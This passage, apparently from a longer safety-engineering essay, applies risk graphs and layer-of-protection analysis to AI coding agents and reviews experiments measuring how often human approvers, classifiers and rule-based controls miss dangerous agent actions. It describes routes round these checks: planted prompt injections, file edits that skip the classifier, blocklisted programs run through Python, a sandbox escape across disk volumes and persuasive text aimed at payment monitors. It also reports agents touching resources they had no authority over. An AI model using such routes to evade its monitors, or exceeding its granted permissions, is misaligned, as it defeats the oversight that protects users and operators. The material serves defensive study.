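
*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades an agent's autonomy by its user's role, from operator to observer. The paper proposes that an outside body use *autonomy certificates* to set the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the tools or the environment, for example by adding a tool that can alter a database.

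Examples in the paper also show why the role is not enough to set an assurance level. If one agent can earn money entirely on its own and another needs a user's simple approval to do the same, a safety framework might treat the first as more dangerous, although the risks are similar. According to the paper, even a fully autonomous agent may be justified in a sandbox where its actions can't affect the outside world.

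In the risk graph, autonomy mainly affects two of the four factors. An agent that works longer without supervision can make more harmful attempts (W), and a user who only observes has less chance of stopping one in time (P). The observer can halt the agent with an emergency switch, but this doesn't restore a database the agent has already deleted. The possible consequences depend mostly on the agent's tools and what they can reach. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) similarly treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of an agent and puts tool use in another.

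In the illustrative graph, a fully autonomous agent that reads harmless files therefore needs no assurance level. An agent that asks before every immediate deletion is much less autonomous, but the assurance it needs is still above level 4. The approval counts towards the required risk reduction, and the company has to get the rest from other measures.

### Coarse classes and double credit

Baybutt's main complaint about the standard graph is that its classes are poor at separating scenarios with very different risks. Exposure and avoidance have only two classes each, and W combines the factors that vary most, which are the frequency of the initiating event and the failure of safeguards.

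In the process graph, consequence class CB, exposure class FB and demand class W2 each cover a tenfold range, so two scenarios with these ratings could differ in risk by a factor of nearly 1,000 and still require the same SIL.

Vague definitions also let analysts double-count the same safeguard. The standard method lists five things to consider when rating avoidance, including how quickly the hazard develops and how easily people would recognise it, and some of these may overlap with other factors. For example, an analyst of the database agent could lower the consequence rating because staff can restore the data from backups, then choose PA for the same reason.

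Baybutt designed an alternative risk graph with six classes for the initiating event. Analysts look up the type of failure in a table instead of estimating its frequency. Safeguards have their own factor, and training and procedures get no credit. In one of his examples, an operator puts the wrong catalyst into a reactor. The alarm gets no credit because the operator would have to react immediately. An automatic quench system gets credit, but the scenario still requires SIL 3.

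This structure would suit agents better than the original graph. System prompts resemble procedures, so they would get no credit as safeguards. An alert would also get no credit if the deletion were immediate. But Baybutt's table depends on decades of data about valves, pumps and operators. An equivalent table for agents would need reliable rates for mistakes such as connecting to the wrong database.

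### Calibration decides the answer

The graphs in the IEC standards are examples, and companies are supposed to calibrate them against their own tolerable risk. This can change the answer completely. Lundteigen and Rausand work through the cell for CD, FB, PB and W2, using a tolerable frequency of one in a million years and a highest demand rate of 0.1 a year:

0.000001 ÷ (1 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.00001

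This is beyond SIL 4, so a single function is not enough. The standard's example graph has SIL 4 in the same cell.

A company can also shift the demand classes. The standard defines them as multiples of a calibration factor, D, which was 1 in the table above. A hazard that arises 0.5 times a year is in W2 if D is 1 and in W3 if D is 0.1, so lowering D raises the requirement by one step even though nothing in the plant has changed.

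The same is true of the agent graph. If the company tolerated permanent loss of customer records once in 100 years, immediate deletion would fall from above level 4 to level 3. LOPA also depends on the target, so this is no reason to prefer it, but a LOPA worksheet shows the target beside the result, whereas in a finished graph the target is only implicit in the class boundaries. The IEC guidance that Omron reprints partly addresses this by telling designers to define every factor in numbers, base the graph on explicit risk targets and state the range of applications for which it is valid. A vendor that publishes a risk graph for agents should do the same, because customers may tolerate much less risk than the vendor assumed.

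### Arithmetic with labels

Another objection is that the scores are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that multiplication is not defined on such a scale. Calculations that ignore this can put risks in the wrong order.

Eight to Late (2009), a blog, explains a related result by the risk analyst Tony Cox. A matrix that combines frequency and severity can rank risks less accurately than random choice when severe events tend to be rarer than mild ones. Agents' permissions may well follow this pattern, since agents often read files and only occasionally delete databases.

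Suppose that in a risk matrix, events are classed as frequent if they happen at least once a year and severe if they cost at least £1 million each. One permission leads to 0.9 incidents a year at £900,000 each, so its incidents are neither frequent nor severe. Another leads to two incidents a year at £20,000 each, so its incidents are frequent but not severe. The matrix ranks the second permission higher, although the first costs about 20 times as much per year.

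The best reply is that a well-designed risk graph isn't really ordinal. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) explains that exposure, avoidance and the probability of the event are numbers between 0 and 1, which designers divide into classes. If the scores are logarithms of those numbers, adding scores is the same as multiplying probabilities. Severity only determines which tolerable frequency applies, as in the agent graph, and is not part of the multiplication.

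The machinery scores fit this explanation only loosely. Pilz gives short visits to a danger zone 5 points if they happen at least hourly and 4 if less often but at least daily. Going from one visit an hour to one a day therefore cuts exposure by a factor of 24 but lowers the score by only one point. At severity 3, the total has to rise by three points to get from the middle of the SIL 1 band to the middle of the SIL 2 band, a tenfold difference in reliability. On a consistent logarithmic scale, that would make each point worth a factor of about 2.

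Numerical classes can make Cox's ranking errors less dangerous, but they don't prevent them, so two risks in different classes can still come out in the wrong order. If the designer calibrates every class for its worst case, a misranked permission gets more protection than it needs, and none gets too little as long as the ratings are correct. Torres-Echeverria warns that companies must check that their graph is this cautious, and notes that raising a function by a single SIL can add tens of thousands of dollars in cost.

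### Screening with a graph, then using LOPA

Process safety experts disagree about whether a better graph can replace LOPA. Primatech's *Use of Risk Matrices and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* says that only LOPA or other quantitative methods can overcome the difficulties of graphs. De Salis thinks a properly designed and calibrated graph can give similar results. Torres-Echeverria replies that the extra design and documentation may use up the time the graph was meant to save. Neither method handles common-cause failure well, which matters for agents because their safeguards often share a model or a harness.

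For agents, a risk graph is probably best used as a first pass. A company could grade every permission with the graph, accept the result for those at level 1 or below, and carry out a LOPA for the rest. Baybutt similarly recommends accepting the graph's result when only a low SIL is needed. The graph and the LOPA would have to use the same tolerable frequencies. Otherwise, a permission might pass the screening even though a LOPA would show it needs more protection.

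Ratings that are too low are the main danger in screening, because nobody looks at those permissions again. The company should therefore also do a LOPA for any permission that a plausible change in one rating would raise to level 2. File editing, for example, got level 1 because staff could reverse a bad edit within a day, but an edit can also create the clean-up script that deletes the production database months later. Reading files also needs a LOPA if a file might contain an administrator's password.

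Both deletion permissions would go to LOPA in any case. The graph can show that they need a lot of protection, but Torres-Echeverria points out that even a well-designed graph can't show that the remaining risk meets a specific target. To show that, the company needs a figure for how often each approver and classifier misses a bad command.

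## Experiments on how often a single layer misses

The database calculation assumed that a person would wrongly approve 1 bad command in 10 and that the classifier would miss 1 in 10. In 2026, several groups measured these rates by presenting people or classifiers with actions they should have blocked and counting how many got through. Classifiers' miss rates ranged from far below 1 in 10 to far above it, while people missed more than 1 in 10 in every experiment.

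### People and a classifier on the same commands

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company replaced manual approval with a classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

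The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, so their miss rate was 0.86. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 0.11. Treating each result as an independent trial gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.84 to 0.88 for the testers and 0.09 to 0.13 for the classifier. The classifier's interval may be too narrow, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used.

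The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their miss rate therefore rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while the classifier's stayed the same.

A company's own staff may catch more dangerous commands than these testers did. The testers had no database to lose, and their expertise is unclear. Anthropic calls them professional testers in the article's text but developers in a chart caption, which Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduces. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a deletion that names the wrong database may be harder to spot. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which only makes sense if those people are much more careful than the testers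 were.

### Approval prompts compared with alarms

Anthropic's testers missed nearly nine times as often as the typical operator answering an alarm, for whom analysts assume a failure probability of 0.1.

People learn to click through permission prompts because the prompts can appear dozens of times in a session and are nearly always harmless, whereas an alarm in a well-run plant sounds rarely and usually means that something is wrong. This habit can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Another difference is that a high-level alarm identifies the problem, while a person who sees a command in a permission prompt has to work out whether there is a problem at all.

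Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the prompt matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four displays to judge 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and some of those looked harmless in isolation. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor but had filled the file with data the user had forbidden it to share.

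| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

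Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, the volunteers had a miss rate of 0.24, although half the requests were unsafe and they had good reason to stay alert.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who work outside the software industry supervise an imaginary personal assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions, or 40%.

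The rate varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 users let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some approvals were probably not mistakes, since a user may be glad of a phone call they didn't request. The closest match to the database case is permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 12 of the 34 allowed (0.35).

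Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This did not improve protection. These participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

None of the approval steps in these experiments was reliable enough for even the lowest safety integrity level (SIL).

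### Why the classifier's results vary

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports earlier tests of the classifier. The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

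In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change is not consent to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier works in two stages, and the intermediate results show that a lower miss rate would mean more false alarms. The first stage, a quick filter, missed only 6.6% of the real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second check on everything the filter flagged reduced false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. An agent rarely has a good reason to delete a production database, so a company could accept many more false alarms for that permission than for running tests.

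Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate when they tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. They gave an agent 128 prompts that asked it to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Similar items nearby belonged to other people or were outside the request. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 targeted items it had no authority to touch, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 (81%).

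Part of the reason is that many actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets an agent make edits to files inside the project without a check, on the grounds that programmers can review and reverse them. In the test, those files included lists of jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or removing an object, it often edited the list instead. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 142 unsafe ones, and all 51 went through.

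The classifier also did poorly on the actions it checked, missing 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocking 22 of 69 harmless ones. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of the agent's tools, so it often lacked the information to identify who owned a job. For the same reason, it might fail to detect that a database the agent calls "old" is the live one.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's sample came from accidents in ordinary work, while their own prompts put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test also used only one model as the agent and four artificial tasks, and it relied on another language model to judge which actions were unsafe. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44.

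Miss rates are much lower when the classifier answers an easier question. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, asked models whether a command had a particular property, such as permanently deleting data, regardless of what the user wanted. With one-sentence definitions, seven leading models missed 2.6% to 7.3% of hazardous actions. When each definition came with examples and counterexamples, they missed 0.5% to 1.3%.

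Real commands may be harder to classify, because a language model wrote the test commands and the scores leave out cases whose correct label was unclear from the command alone. Beno also works for a company that is developing such a product. Long commands were a particular weakness. On a sample of 20 actions above 16 kilobytes, ten models' detection rate fell from 100% to 65% when they received only the beginning of each action.

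Still, the narrow question may be enough for the database. A company can decide that its agent must never delete a production database, whatever the user seems to want. The classifier then doesn't have to interpret consent, which caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

### The database with measured miss rates

Using the miss rates from Anthropic's August experiment, the calculation becomes:

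1 × 0.86 × 0.11 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00095 losses a year

This is more than nine times the target of 0.0001. Almost all of the increase comes from the approver, who now reduces the risk by only 14%. Without the approval step, the company would lose its records about 0.0011 times a year. To meet the target with both layers in place, the deletion delay would need a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.001 instead of 0.01.

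The next table shows how much the choice of experiment matters. Each row keeps the delay's PFD at 0.01 and assumes that the approver and the classifier miss commands independently. Other experiments have tested that assumption.

| Source of the miss rates | Approver | Classifier | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 (the target) |
| Anthropic's testers and classifier, August 2026 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.00095 |
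| The same, after 50 or more prompts | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.0010 |
| Best approval display, same classifier | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.00026 |
| Anthropic's testers, ambiguous commands | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.0060 |
| Anthropic's testers, narrow rule with examples | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.00009 |

Only the narrow rule meets the target, and its miss rate comes from tests on synthetic commands. The 0.01 for the delay looks doubtful, because the delay also relies on a person. If staff missed 1 alert in 10, every figure in the last column would be about ten times higher.

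The same problem could affect the lock that needs a second person's credential. The agent's bad command fails if that person starts the deletion themselves. But if the agent can request the credential and the person grants it as readily as Anthropic's testers approved commands, the lock's PFD is about 0.86.

### Deterministic controls

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that deterministic controls almost never fail. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, they switched such controls on and off in six coding agents. The agents worked on ordinary programming tasks, but the researchers had planted misleading instructions in files, tools and web services. They checked whether specific harmful effects had occurred, such as a deleted table or a leaked secret.

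Dividing the number of effects with the control by the number without it gives a rough PFD. This assumes that the agents attempted the same actions in both cases.

| Control | Effects without it | Effects with it | Rough PFD | Change in task checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 137 of 240 | 2 of 240 | 0.015 | −24.5 points |
| List of forbidden commands | 100 of 240 | 3 of 240 | 0.03 | +5.2 points |
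| Read-only mode | 10 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 0.1 | −34.0 points |
| Limits on file locations | 152 of 160 | 75 of 160 | 0.49 | +0.3 points |
| List of permitted commands | 353 of 360 | 180 of 360 | 0.51 | −1.5 points |

The PFD for read-only mode is very uncertain because only ten effects occurred without it. Network isolation and read-only mode also blocked much of the legitimate work. They suit an agent that doesn't need network or write access, and using them amounts to removing that permission.

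Results varied widely between agents. Limits on file locations stopped every harmful effect in two agents, but in two others 75 of 80 still occurred. A fixed rule either covers the route an agent takes or does not, so an average PFD of 0.49 describes none of these four agents. In one trial, the list of permitted commands blocked a malicious program, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list.

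Lists of forbidden commands may also be weaker than the table suggests. In one agent whose list users can't switch off, 24 of 60 harmful effects still occurred. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested several layers of fixed rules against 117 disguised dangerous commands. Rules that matched the text of a command let 43.6% through. A fuller system with an operating-system sandbox let 7.7% through, but that figure came partly from simulating the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the commands for real, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. These were not the five the simulation had predicted, so the agreement between the two rates was partly luck.

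Only one of those five was a clear escape from the sandbox. It deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, on a different disk volume. The sandbox restricted such deletions only on the workspace's own volume. A company that stores its database on another volume could have the same gap without knowing it.

The tests also uncovered two dangerous faults in the program that enforced Jing's rules. It accepted the same approval more than once, and it didn't detect when someone changed an approved file before it ran. The program had only 1,635 lines, and based on Bishop's example, a program of that length would be expected to have about 0.2 dangerous faults. A short program therefore doesn't justify a low PFD unless its developers work as carefully as those in Bishop's example.

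### Rare and hostile commands

As with typed commands and scripts, the classifier's PFD depends on the mix of commands it faces. Suppose that 80% of an agent's bad deletions resemble the clear cases in Anthropic's August experiment and 20% resemble the ambiguous commands that the classifier checked in the stress test. The classifier's PFD would then be:

0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.70 ≈ 0.23

If another tenth of all bad deletions happened through file edits that bypass the classifier, the PFD would rise to about 0.31. A company that sees one bad command a year cannot know this mix in advance.

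Developers usually have to invent the worst test cases because serious mistakes are rare. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak), by the makers of the coding tool Cursor, describes a test set of 6,122 labelled actions built from about 12 hours of their own developers' sessions. Those sessions contained too few serious mistakes, so Cursor's makers generated examples in which an agent read secrets or touched production data. They don't publish a miss rate.

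Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly, because their classifier might allow an action six times out of ten and block it the other four. If each attempt were independent, an agent that tried such an action three times would have a 94% chance of getting it through at least once. Testing each action only once would not reveal this.

Rarity may affect people even more. Hossain and colleagues warn that approvers who seldom see a violation may stop looking for one. None of these experiments followed an approver through months of harmless prompts or tested the arrangement most like a plant alarm, in which a trained person sees a prompt only when an agent tries to delete something important. Such a person might do much better than Anthropic's testers, but a company would have to measure this before claiming 0.1.

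To measure misses under attack, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

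Another test that Anthropic commissioned seems more reassuring. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. The 3 ÷ *n* rule would give an upper bound on the success rate of 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if the ten attempts at each scenario were nearly identical.

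We can learn little about the classifier's PFD from this result in any case. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models, which is less than one in 720, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The test is better evidence that the models rarely obeyed these instructions, which the attackers had optimised against an older model.

Willison wants more independent confirmation before he trusts the result. He describes an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to download some files with a second package before running the tests. The second package steals the user's data. The command to run it looks like normal setup work, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise the attack.

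## Experiments on layers that fail together

The loss frequencies based on measured miss rates depend on the assumption that the approver and the classifier miss commands independently. In the 1980s, two computer scientists tested the same assumption of independence on separately written programs and found it badly wrong.

### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, which some critical systems use, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs them all and follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input, so the majority should be far more reliable than any single version. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

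Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

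If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one program left out the fact that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

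Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had described the work inaccurately. In the original paper, they had covered only one application and had not claimed that the technique never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of the programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

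Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, while groups of three that followed the majority failed on 131. More than two thirds of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. An extra layer can therefore be worth having even when multiplying failure probabilities greatly exaggerates its value.

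### Errors that language models share

Leading language models share much of their training data, so one might expect them to resemble the students. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore miss fewer bad commands but be less independent of each other.

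Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences related to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

independent votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

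Here *k* is the number of models. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. "Wrong" means a model disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings of unclear sentences.

Choosing a monitor from another developer seems to help only slightly. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models in a cross-family pair accepted a false statement almost as often, 8.9% of the time compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the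 verdicts, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

All of these errors occurred on questions that nobody designed to deceive the models. An attacker can look for a weakness that several monitors share, so joint failures under attack need a separate experiment.

### Twelve monitors for one payment

Zanolini (2026) ran such an experiment on payments in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. An agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice and attaches a written justification. Monitors then compare the account number, amount and other details with the evidence. The evidence comes from the invoice e-mail, the supplier's record in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal, each of which contains enough information to judge the payment.

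Each of the twelve monitors pairs one of four small models, from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, with one of the three sources. It reads the proposed payment, the justification and only that source. An attacker can therefore reach all twelve monitors through the justification, or four of them by tampering with one source. The attacker may want the monitors to approve a fraudulent payment or block a correct one.

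Zanolini pre-registered the hypotheses and success criteria before running the tests. A pilot with 2,200 test cases combined both kinds of error in a single list of sets of monitors that could fail together. Two of these sets covered all twelve monitors. Under the pilot's theory, this meant no approval rule could stop every fraud and still let every correct payment through. The pilot's criteria then ruled out the planned larger study.

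But both of those sets came from attacks that blocked correct payments. Attacks that got fraudulent payments approved had affected much smaller groups. Zanolini therefore pre-registered a new study that separated the two kinds of error, with 6,560 new cases and stronger attacks.

The new study confirmed the pattern. The only attacks that got frauds approved in at least half of the cases came through a source, and they fooled only the monitors that read that source. In 99.9% of the fraud cases, all the monitors that approved the fraud had read the same source.

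Part of this follows from the design, because a forged invoice cannot mislead a monitor that never reads it. The result for the justification is more informative, because all twelve monitors read it and persuasive text there could have made them all approve a fraud. No text came close to doing so, and the most successful one got its target model to approve 8.3% of the frauds the attacker practised on.

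Pairs of monitors that read the same source tended to fail together under attack (a rank correlation of about 0.7), but, surprisingly, pairs that used the same model did not (0.01). Joint errors on ordinary payments also did not predict joint failures under attack, so a company that tested its monitors only on ordinary cases could misjudge how they would fail under attack.

Blocking correct payments was much easier. The attacker wrote 38 texts for the justification, each aimed at one or two of the models. All 38 made Mistral AI's model reject at least half of the correct payments, whichever model they were aimed at. None made Google's model, the smallest of the four, reject that many on average across its three monitors. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, these failures almost disappeared.

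Later runs, which were not pre-registered, tested larger models. Planted text never led Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon to approve a fraud, and it led them to block only one correct payment. They still approved frauds whenever the source they read contained the attacker's account number. A more capable model does not help, because it correctly compares the payment with a false record. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, behaved more like the small models and rejected 45% of correct payments when the justification contained hostile text.

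Most of these attacks were developed against the small models. A search aimed at Opus also failed to get any fraud approved, but it cost only about $76, and a serious attacker could spend far more.

### Counting sources instead of votes

If a successful fraud comes through one source and fools only the monitors that read it, a company can require approval from monitors that have read at least two different sources. The next table compares this rule with several ways of counting votes, using attacks that Zanolini had not used to tune any of them.

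| Payment goes through if | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The approving monitors have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| A weighted vote passes | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any 5 of the 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| A majority approves | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99.3% |

The weighted vote, which gives more weight to monitors that had made fewer errors, was the best of the counting rules. Its disadvantage was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 9.8). Many of the correct payments in this test were under attack, so all the rules would block fewer correct payments on an ordinary day.

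The few frauds that got past the two-source rule did so when the attacker had forged one source and a monitor reading another source happened to approve the payment by mistake. A stricter version of the rule, designed to block fraud even after one such mistake, let no frauds through but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

### The attack that defeated all twelve

Zanolini had also predicted that some rule would be both safe and usable against every attack in the study, but none was. One text, aimed at Google's model, made ten of the twelve monitors reject correct payments. The two monitors that still approved them had both read the invoice.

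If the company accepts approval from those two monitors alone, an attacker can get a fraud through by forging the invoice. If it does not, the planted text blocks correct payments. The votes look the same in both cases, so no rule for combining them can tell the fraud from the correct payment. Zanolini reports this as a negative result for the twelve monitors.

Adding a rule engine solved the problem. It compares the payment's details with the accounting system's record, so persuasive text has no effect on it. Under the same attack, the rule engine and the two invoice readers all approve the correct payment, and together they have read two sources. A forged invoice still fools only the invoice readers. The pre-registered plan included the version with a rule engine, so it was chosen before the failure occurred. With the rule engine, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and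 the best counting rule blocked 5.8%.

One rule engine does not protect against every attacker. If planted text made all the language models reject a payment, only the rule engine would approve it, and the two-source rule would block the payment. According to Zanolini, three rule engines on three independent records would withstand such an attack even if the attacker also forged one of the records. If all three sources were structured records, no language model would be needed.

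In the database example, the approver and the classifier both judge the text of the command, so they count as one source. The storage platform's record of which database the connection reaches could be a second source, and the company's list of production systems could be a third. A rule engine could check both the record and the list, because identifying a database takes no judgement. But if a script builds the list from the platform's labels, one wrong label makes both wrong, so they count as a single source.

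Persuasion might still work against monitors of coding agents. Zanolini cites work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which optimised text made such monitors let harmful actions pass. Similar text could fool monitors from several sources at once. The payment monitors may also have been unusually hard to fool because Zanolini had adjusted their instructions on ordinary payments before the attacks. A monitor can compare a payment's account number and amount, but a change to a program often has nothing so definite to compare.

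### How often the approver and the classifier both miss

An analyst who knows two layers' miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, but not how their misses overlap can still put limits on the chance that both miss. Gorbett and colleagues give the standard result:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ chance that both miss ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' miss rate was 0.86 and the classifier's was 0.11. The chance that both miss a command can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.11. It is 0.11 if the testers approved every command the classifier missed, and 0 if they refused all of those commands, which would have taken nearly all of their few refusals.

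Anthropic published enough detail to calculate the real overlap. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so both missed 110 commands, or about 0.104 of the total. The next table uses this fraction in the database calculation, assuming one bad command a year and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 for the deletion delay.

| How the misses overlap | Chance that both miss | Database losses per year |
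|---|---|---|
| The approver catches everything the classifier misses | 0 | 0 |
| They miss independently | 0.095 | 0.00095 |
| As in Anthropic's experiment | 0.104 | 0.00104 |
| The approver catches nothing the classifier misses | 0.11 | 0.0011 |

Assuming independence did little harm here, because an approver who misses 86% of commands adds almost no protection. The testers did even worse on the commands that the classifier allowed, which are the ones where the company would need them. They refused only 5% of these, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. The approver's PFD as a second check behind the classifier is therefore about 0.95 instead of 0.86.

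To meet the target of 0.0001 losses a year, the approver would have to catch about 91% of the commands that the classifier misses. A company that wants to claim this catch rate should test its approvers on those missed commands. Even to support a PFD of 0.1, it would need 30 of them, and the approvers would have to catch all 30. To find that many, the company would have to run about 270 bad commands through the classifier if its miss rate is 0.11, or about 3,000 if it is 0.01.

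The overlap matters much more when both layers are good. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the values between the two limits, where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses:

chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In the study, the errors in models' written answers had an average correlation of 0.25. If two monitors each missed 10% of bad commands and their errors had the same correlation, both would miss about 3.3% of bad commands, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The correlation plays the same role as the beta factor.

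Measuring how often pairs of layers fail together does not show how often three or more do. Suppose three monitors each miss 10 of 100 bad commands, and every pair has exactly one miss in common. Each pair looks independent, because 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. If each pair shares a different miss, no command gets past all three monitors. If all three miss the same command, 1 in 100 gets through, which is ten times the 1 in 1,000 that multiplication predicts.

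Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in practice. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%. With only 17 problems, the size of the gap is uncertain, but a company would have to test all its layers together.

The upper limit of 0.0011 losses a year also assumes that the deletion delay fails independently of the approver and the classifier. If one misunderstanding could make all three fail, the upper limit on their combined PFD would be the delay's own PFD. That would allow up to 0.01 losses a year, a hundred times the target.

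### What it costs when every layer must agree

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), any one layer can stop the accident. For an agent, this means every layer must approve an action before it goes ahead, so each new layer stops some bad actions but also blocks some good ones.

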